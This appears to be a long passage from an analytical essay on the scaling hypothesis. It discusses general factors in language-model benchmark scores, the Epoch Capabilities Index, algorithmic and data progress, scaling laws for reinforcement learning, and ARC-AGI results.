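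Some of the variation in scores that a general factor misses is easy to interpret. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, plus a negative correlation that the factor didn't explain between HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and TruthfulQA, which includes questions that can lead a model to repeat popular errors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a borderline second component, which combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics.

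### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the common dimension into a single score. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. Each benchmark also has a slope s, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

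expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model 20 points above it should score 88%.

Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but models tested on several of them show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty. If the same model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, the new one is harder. A later model tested only on the new benchmark can then be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI fixes the scale's units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

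The equation gives each model only one C, and a higher C raises the expected score on every benchmark. It therefore can't represent one model being better than another at mathematics but worse at coding, and treats the mismatch as error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities.

The index assumes a single dimension, so evidence for one has to come from the underlying scores. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories, so the subject of a test made surprisingly little difference. But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

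The index does predict some results on tests it doesn't include. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasting in simulated worlds, reports a correlation of 0.86 between its combined score and the index. The test separates stronger models from weaker ones well, but an individual model's rank is uncertain.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The previous high was 169, shared by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five-point gain equals about four months of progress. But the size of a point depends on the equation, so equal gains on the index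 needn't be equal gains in ability.

### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations like Spearman's could arise without any general ability. In his sampling model, the mind contains a great many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. We can work through a simple version with 1,000 elements and tests that each use 500, chosen at random:

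1. Two tests have about 250 elements in common.
2. People differ independently in how well each element works, and a test score is the sum of its 500 elements. Half of what makes people differ on one test therefore also affects the other, so the correlation is 0.5.
3. With 12 such tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.5) / 12, or 54%, of the variance.

This is within the usual range for people, but the example contains only overlapping tests and no general ability. Benchmarks for language models also overlap, since nearly all of them require a model to read instructions and answer in a particular format.

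Models' scores can show a general factor even if every test measures a separate skill, because some companies put far more into training than others. Suppose 12 tests measure 12 separate skills. Differences in training effort move all of a model's scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Independent differences in each skill add variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between any two tests is then 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8, and the first component accounts for 82% of the variance. In Zhu's data, the average correlation was 0.79 and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance.

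Separate skills and unequal effort would therefore be enough to produce the observed pattern. A general ability that grows with training would also produce it, so a large first factor alone gives premise 4 very little support.

### Comparing models of similar size, date or compute

Comparisons between models that had similar amounts of training are more informative. In the example of 12 separate skills, the correlations would disappear among models with equal training effort. If they remain in real data, something other than effort must be improving many skills at once. Researchers have tried to remove the effects of model size or release date by subtracting the score that each would predict:

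| Study | Held constant | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | Number of parameters | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The general factor shrank in each study but didn't disappear. The drop in Zhu's study was uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. The best evidence on compute comes from the 58 models in that study with known training compute. Among these models, adjusting for both date and compute lowered the first factor's share by 9.3 points, too little to explain a factor anywhere near that large.

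Kearns nevertheless regards the dominant factor as mostly a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis of 19 reasoning tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But a version that left size out and only rescaled the scores gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to explain most of the difference from the standard analysis. When Zhu rescaled scores in a similar way, the first factor's share rose to 92%, so these percentages depend partly on the analyst's choices.

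None of these adjustments holds all training effort constant. Two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text. Even at equal compute, one company may have cleaner data, more practice tasks and better engineers than another. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, practice accounted for most of the newer models' apparently general lead.

Finding no general factor would have been ambiguous too. If general ability depended only on compute, as the scaling hypothesis predicts, models with equal compute would all have the same amount of it, so it would not make their scores correlate. Factor analysis of those models could therefore miss it.

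Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have begun to specialise. Its share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among the four released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24. When five tests have nearly equal weights, this average must be about −1/4, because removing their common average leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one test means lower ones elsewhere. It is more informative that correlations stayed positive between the two hardest tests, of competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between the tests of simple arithmetic problems and short programs.

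### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Models can differ greatly even when one factor dominates their scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

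*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that both companies' previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had scored 65% in an October round. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model improved a great deal at this work and OpenAI's didn't, although both companies' scores on the index rose. The October round had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could explain part of this difference.

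A gap of this size is also less surprising than it looks. An index that explains 77% of the variance on a test, as Zhu's simple average did, still has a typical error of nearly half the standard deviation of the scores (√0.23 = 0.48). If models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is about 10 points, and two models with the same index would commonly differ by 13 or 14 points.

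The general factor also explains less of the difference in scores among models of similar strength. In the example of 12 separate skills, suppose we look only at the strongest models, and overall effort moves their scores by 5 points instead of 20. The correlation between tests falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the first component's share falls from 82% to 27%. The same index can therefore reliably distinguish a 2023 model from a 2026 one but still be a poor guide to which of two leading models to use.

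People often cite another kind of unevenness, in which one developer's results differ across tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Serving code could be harder for every model, so this gap isn't evidence against a single dimension. But it shows that a model's strengths differ from a person's, which matters for AGI.

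Evidence against a single dimension has to come from reversals, where one model is better at one task and another model is better at a different one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, soon after its release, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on a version for software engineering. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at software engineering but came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

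Mantell and Stewart report that the best models in the October results generally did well on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, but worse on designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Because many benchmarks focus on work that a program can check, a general factor calculated from them may mainly measure how well models do clearly defined tasks.

### Whether human test concepts apply to models

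Psychologists distinguish the statistical *g*, which summarises correlations between tests, from a psychological *g* that would cause them. Most accept the statistical *g*, but many doubt the psychological one. The same distinction applies to models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* uses factor analysis but describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive.

The concept of a general ability is less well supported for models than for people because the two groups of test-takers are so different. Researchers can choose people from a population that nobody designed to pass the tests, whereas companies build each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much of the same text as competing models, and know which benchmarks it will face. Zhu's 96 entries also included only 89 distinct models, because some appeared at several effort settings.

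Human tests also rely on assumptions about what a correct answer means. If a student solves an arithmetic problem, a teacher can assume that the student could solve it with different names in the story. Kearns cites studies in which such changes, or a simple rewording, drastically altered models' scores. A person who passes a law exam can probably also remember what a client said last week, but the exam doesn't test that, and a model may pass without being able to do it.

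David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in 591 models but preferred to call it achievement. According to Krakauer, they thought it resembled crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. This interpretation is close to Chollet's view of language models. Ilić and Gignac's sample largely predates reasoning models, so the result may be out of date.

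*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* suggests adding tests of more basic mental abilities, adapted from the tests neuropsychologists use with people. These tests could reveal differences that current benchmarks miss, but a test that isolates working memory in a person may measure something else in a model.

The general factor in people is useful partly because it predicts things outside the tests, such as educational attainment and job performance. Developers can check whether a general score for models does the same without settling what intelligence is, but few have. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53% of which came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. The forecasting results give some support to using the Epoch Capabilities Index to judge broad differences between models, but the results on Epoch AI's own work suggest that it is much less reliable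 for choosing between the best two.

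## Whether the recipe stayed the same while compute grew

Progress from 2019 to 2026 is good evidence for the scaling hypothesis only if developers were using the same recipe at a larger scale (premise 5). OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is a convenient starting point because its recipe was short. OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next token of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and did no further training after that.

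### What developers changed after GPT-2

Developers still begin by training a transformer to predict tokens, but they have changed the data, parts of the network and nearly everything they do after this first stage.

An open copy of GPT-2's dataset contains about 9 billion tokens. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that by 2025, open collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to find the pages most likely to improve a model's performance. Leading developers also use up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

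Many large models now use mixture-of-experts layers. These replace one big block of the network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

After pretraining, developers give a model instruction training, which uses examples of requests with good answers and often rewards the answers people prefer. GPT-2 had no instruction training and just continued whatever text a user typed. Developers then use RL on tasks where a program can check the model's answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its R1-Zero model, only 3.75% of the pretraining compute, and that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November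 2025 that companies now seemed to use more compute on RL than on pretraining, though he based this on Twitter posts.

Models with this training write out long reasoning before they answer. They also use tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and work in teams. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a mode in which several agents reason in parallel about one question. Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that in August Meta released a newer version, trained together with Meta's own coding tool.

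### Better settings and new ingredients

To judge premise 5, we need to distinguish better settings for the old recipe from new ingredients. A change is a better setting if the model learns from the same kind of information as before but gets more out of each operation. It is a new ingredient if it gives the model information or feedback that the old recipe couldn't have supplied at any scale. Developers can add some ingredients just once, but if they have to add more for every new skill, the recipe keeps getting longer and is no longer simple in the sense that matters here.

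| Change since GPT-2 | Kind of change | More work for each skill? |
|---|---|---|
| General filters for web text | Better setting | No |
| Examples commissioned from specialists | New ingredient | Usually |
| More text per parameter | Better setting | No |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Better setting | No |
| Instruction training | New ingredient | Mostly no |
| RL on checkable tasks | New ingredient | Yes, if each skill needs its own environments |
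| Longer reasoning before answering | Better setting | No |
| Tools | New ingredient | Sometimes |
| Teams of agents | Better setting | No |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. A general tool such as a command line gives a model access to thousands of programs, so adding it once can help with many skills. Long reasoning counts as a setting because it uses more compute on an ability that RL has already trained.

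RL is the most important case. Unlike web text, it can show a model which of its own attempts work. Amodei would probably not call RL a new ingredient, because his 2017 list already allowed for an objective based on reward. On that reading, the recipe has hardly changed. But almost every successful AI system would confirm a hypothesis that allows any scalable objective and any broad data, so that hypothesis is much less informative than the claim that GPT-2's recipe needed only more compute.

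### Measuring progress as compute saved

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. If an old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is tenfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to 230 published models and estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold per year.

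Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones, such as earlier optimisers and ways of encoding a token's position. Most of the modern components saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, saved a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. (An LSTM is an older network that reads tokens in order and carries a running summary forward.)

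The gap between the LSTM and the transformer grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extended to the budgets of 2017 it would be about 77-fold, and at 2023 budgets of 1.3 × 10²² operations it would reach 352-fold. This happens when two methods have different exponents. If the reducible loss of the old method falls as C^(−b₁) and that of the new one as C^(−b₂), matching the two losses gives:

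compute saved ∝ C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

With equal exponents, the saving is the same at every scale. With hypothetical exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the saving would grow as C^0.2, so a millionfold increase in compute would make it 16 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that moving from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and that everything else they counted reduced it by a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and perhaps comes from better data or many small improvements.

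These figures are uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 estimate is a very long extrapolation. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. Large LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, which few people have tried.

If the result is roughly right, it favours premise 5 in one respect. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so much of the apparent stream of new inventions was the transformer becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew. The result also bears on Gwern's guess that recurrent networks would have worked too, since it implies that they might have, but only with several hundred times the compute.

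The measured rate of progress also depends on which method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but by zero relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

This is less of a problem for comparisons over a single year. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses at how companies calculate the gain from better methods and illustrates it with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of about three. Some of that gain could come from the larger compute budget. To remove this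 effect, the company would test the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model, the gain at constant compute would be 2.5.

Davidson expects the correction for compute growth to be small, because budgets don't grow enormously in a year. If so, most of the gains companies now report would remain without more compute, which would mean their recipes are improving. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed to check this.

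### Better data

Patel and Han compared the gains from better data and better model design. For each of several years from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They report a combined gain of 1.57 times per year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the two separate factors.

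*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued for the same conclusion a year earlier. It attributes even RL's success partly to data. RL can only reward a model when it succeeds, and pretrained models had become good enough to succeed sometimes.

Gundlach and colleagues emphasized the transformer instead, but they measured something else. They started from LSTMs and compared losses on the same kind of text, which can't show the benefit of choosing different text. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, after the switch to transformers, and measured test scores. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes both findings seriously, but warns that changing some assumptions could shift such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

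The Pile, a dataset that added medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions to web text, surprisingly did much worse than the older Reddit-based collection. Patel and Han explain that their benchmarks mostly consist of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which patents and code don't help with much. A dataset can therefore look better because it resembles the test. Filters that choose pages by their effect on scores also favor such data, so part of the twelvefold gain may be wider coverage of the material in benchmarks.

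Filtering could also help large models less than small ones, because large models have more capacity to spare for poor text. And a developer who filters too strictly will have to repeat the same pages many times in training.

### Keeping larger models trainable

Compute saved is a poor measure of some changes to the model. Patel and Han think the main value of model research was to make larger training runs possible at all, since many things break as networks and computer clusters grow. For more compute to keep helping, five conditions have to hold:

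1. The objective must keep rewarding a closer match to the data, with no shortcut that satisfies it early.
2. The data must contain a nearly endless supply of learnable patterns, from common to rare, and must resemble the work people want done.
3. The architecture must be able to represent those patterns and stay numerically stable as it grows.
4. The optimiser and its settings must keep lowering the loss throughout a long run.
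5. The hardware and software must be able to run the training at all.

Next-token prediction on web text meets the first condition well, but the others need continual work. A programming error that gives a model a trace of the token it should be predicting may ruin a large network but do no harm in a small one, which can't exploit it. Simple optimisers that work for other networks often fail on large transformers. Enlarging a network that fails any of these conditions often doesn't improve it, which helps explain why researchers took so long to discover scaling.

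Work on stability and infrastructure fits premise 5, because it lets developers run much the same recipe at a larger scale. The second condition is harder to reconcile with that premise, because developers have to change what the model learns from when web text has too few examples of the work they want it to do.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

RL provides much less information per operation than pretraining. A model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score for all of them. Patel, interviewing Amodei in February 2026, said there was no publicly known scaling law for RL. Researchers had published several fits by then, but none had the standing of the Chinchilla law.

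Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly with mathematics problems and a model of 8 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved, R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how steep the climb is, and was about 2 in the best recipe. With B at 2, a run makes 1% of its gain by a tenth of C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid. A hundredfold increase in compute can therefore take a model from almost no improvement to almost its ceiling on that set of problems, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

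Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve forecast performance only on familiar kinds of question.

The performance ceiling that RL training approaches as compute grows depends on the recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, and a larger model outperformed a smaller one while using a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that looked better at small budgets fell behind at large ones. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) concludes that RL results look less like a single law than a record of what each developer changed.

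Other studies have found straighter curves. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that the share of wrong answers fell as a power law in compute. Larger models learned faster, but this advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. Meta reported that Muse Spark's success rate on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of RL training steps, and its accuracy on unseen tasks rose smoothly.

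A straight line and an S-curve can both fit the same results, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs and could hardly tell the fits apart. When they continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. So when Amodei says that performance rises with the logarithm of training time, he may be describing the middle of an S-curve, before it levels off.

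How much RL can achieve also depends on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chess, where the researchers could control everything a model had seen. They pretrained models on human games and then used RL on puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

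The choice of training problems can change the scaling exponent. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on logic problems with increasing numbers of steps. The compute needed grew as the number of steps to the power 1.33 when training built up from easy problems to hard ones, and to the power 2.36 when it used only hard problems. Problems with ten times as many steps would therefore need about 21 times the compute with the first method and 229 times with the second.

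### Whether broad training generalises

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei told Patel that he expects broader RL to lead to the kind of generalisation that broader training text led to between GPT-1 and GPT-2. The comparison is suggestive, but GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so the breadth of the text wasn't the only thing that changed.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value of breadth directly. They trained agents on coding, web and app tasks, among others, and varied one kind of diversity at a time. Their measure of loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate. From their exponents, we can work out what a tenfold increase in each kind of data would do:

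| Ten times more | Exponent | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as code repositories or apps | 0.44 | 64% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 22% |

The exact exponents vary between settings, and He and colleagues claim only that their order is consistent, as it was in all 21 settings they tried. The coding and app tests used repositories and apps that were new to the model, so variety did help with unfamiliar ones. How developers spend compute also matters. Two runs with the same compute but different mixes of data ended 14 percentage points apart.

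*Agent-World* (2026) raised the number of training environments from none to nearly 2,000, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Gains slowed after 500 environments. *SPADE* (2026) lists other studies in which more environments improved generalisation. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers often don't vary the software through which an agent acts. Doing so could make training broader still.

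These results support Amodei on generalisation to new examples of a familiar kind of work, but transfer to different kinds of work has been much less reliable. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics barely helped with code or science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues gave two models the same mathematics training, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Both studies used narrow training, so Amodei could reasonably answer that they resemble GPT-1. Studies of broader training show steady gains with diminishing returns, and none has yet found a point at which training on many kinds of task suddenly makes a model good at other kinds. The leading companies may have trained models on far more environments than any public study has.

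### Three forecasts after 2026

Amodei's forecast has held up well so far. Models improved quickly during 2026, and published RL curves mostly rose as he described. He also expected models to handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years. That deadline hasn't passed, but OpenAI's agents still failed three-quarters of the company's tasks that involved writing code to serve models. He said models already generalised substantially from work a program can check to work it can't. In Epoch AI's autumn tests, the best models did better on clearly defined tasks than on designing experiments, which suggests that a gap remains.

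Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research. He agreed that a hundredfold increase in scale would make models different, but doubted that it would transform everything. Progress has continued since then, as the Navier–Stokes proof alone shows, but his claim was about what more scale would do, and it is still untested. A test would require a company to keep its recipe constant while its training compute grew a hundredfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, that takes more than three years, and no company has kept its recipe constant for that long.

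Research has continued to matter as compute has grown. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods and data, and says it can now match its previous model with less than a tenth of the compute. Two such improvements would match the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute.

Sutskever's deeper complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. People quickly and reliably learn even subjects as recent as programming, which suggests to him that they have a better way of learning, not just better inherited knowledge. He therefore seems to think a simple recipe exists but we don't have it.

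In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objected to the need for custom-made environments. Developers were still building them in 2026. Meta said in August that it had made its training environments more diverse, and a company that sells such environments sponsored Patel's interview with Amodei. This is good evidence that current models don't learn new software as people do, but they might still reach AGI, since an inefficient method can work if someone pays for enough environments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that needing millions of recorded attempts at every job probably wouldn't stop AI progress from accelerating.

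The objection would be much weaker if AI systems could build the environments themselves. "Generate many varied environments and train on them" is a short instruction that doesn't need to be extended for each new skill. A study by He and colleagues found that developers could add about nine artificial environments for each real one before results began to deteriorate, compared with about three artificial tasks for each real task. So automation already reduces the human work considerably, but doesn't yet remove it. The leading developers haven't published how many environments people still build for each new skill, though they could easily count them.

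## Evidence that would separate general learning from wider coverage

Only the companies can count how many training environments they build for each new skill. Everyone else needs cases where general learning and wider coverage predict different results, and advocates of the scaling hypothesis have often not specified any.

### Predictions that can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the scaling hypothesis can't be proven wrong if it predicts only that some unforeseen ability will appear. Supporters can count any new ability, such as composing music, as a success, and if none appears, they can wait for a larger model. The power law for loss could be proven wrong if the curve flattened, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting unless loss is related to ability.

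As a remedy, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin propose preregistration, a common practice in the social sciences in which researchers publish their hypothesis, test and method of analysis before they have any results. They also want a theory of what a model's abilities are for. Great apes that do well on one test of understanding what others believe tend to do well on similar tests, and evolution explains this because apes have to cooperate and compete. Nobody has a comparable explanation for language models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that the lack of one doesn't make models unintelligent, just as things were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer.

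A supporter could, however, register a method for choosing tasks instead of naming an ability. For example, once training has finished, a panel could write 200 tasks in randomly chosen fields, and the supporter could predict how much the average score will rise with each tenfold increase in compute. If the scores stayed flat, the prediction would be wrong. The objection therefore holds against the hypothesis as people usually state it, but a supporter can meet it by registering a prediction like this one.

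Registration alone isn't enough either. Krajewski and colleagues forecast benchmark scores to within about two points, but both accounts expected those scores to rise.

### How far a result should move the odds

A result is useful evidence if one account makes it much more likely than the other does. In Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

new odds = old odds × P(result, if learning is general) / P(result, if only coverage widens)

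Suppose someone starts out thinking the two accounts equally likely. The likelihoods below are illustrative guesses:

| Result | If learning is general | If only coverage widens | Ratio | Probability of general learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth benchmark curve | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Success on tasks no developer targeted | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 86% |
| Failure on those tasks | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 31% |

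About 33 independent smooth curves would change the odds as much as one success on untargeted tasks. Real curves aren't independent, because the same few companies train most of the models.

The most important number in the table is 0.10, which is above zero because nobody can be sure that a model's training data contained nothing similar to the test. If undetected overlap raised it to 0.40, the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5 and the final probability from 86% to 60%. Knowing what a model trained on can therefore matter more than making the test harder.

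### Five tests

| Test | Prediction if learning is general | Prediction if only coverage widens |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up a frozen recipe, then score the models on tasks written afterwards | Scores rise with scale even on unfamiliar kinds of task | Scores rise only on tasks that resemble the training data |
| Train by RL in one field and test in distant ones | Distant scores rise too, more so in larger models | Gains stay close to the training field |
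| Remove a skill's data, then teach the skill | Larger models learn it from few examples | Every model needs about as much data as before |
| Train only on text from before a certain date, then test on later discoveries | Larger models can reach some of the discoveries | Models do well only on small variations of what was known |
| Count the examples needed for a new skill as scale grows | The number falls steadily | The number falls only for skills close to the training data |

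Researchers have carried out parts of all five, mostly for other purposes.

### New tasks and the ARC puzzles

The ARC puzzles come closest to tasks that no developer could prepare for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill at new tasks, given its built-in knowledge and experience. A high score alone doesn't show intelligence under this definition, because a developer can produce skill at any fixed task with enough practice or built-in rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as people do.

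Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly solved them all in September. ARC Prize reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up a shorthand to track the game and plan moves.

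Scores depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. ARC Prize published the scores for GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports those for the other three models:

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
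|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at these simple-looking games because it was losing its reasoning between moves, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The low scores had looked like a sign of narrow coverage because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Testing with the adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

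These results are strong evidence that language models can pick up a new skill on the spot, but weaker evidence that the skill came from general learning. The scored games were not public, but people could play sample games online for months before GPT-6 Astra's result. A company could have trained its model on thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did.

ARC-AGI-2 results show how much specialised preparation can raise scores. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from hidden puzzles. But Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That model is about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla, and few people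 would call it a general learner.

Another top-ranked system relied heavily on human design. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run offline on a few graphics processors. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents tested their guesses in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, so everything it learned about them during play was in its context and those files. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 on the public leaderboards.

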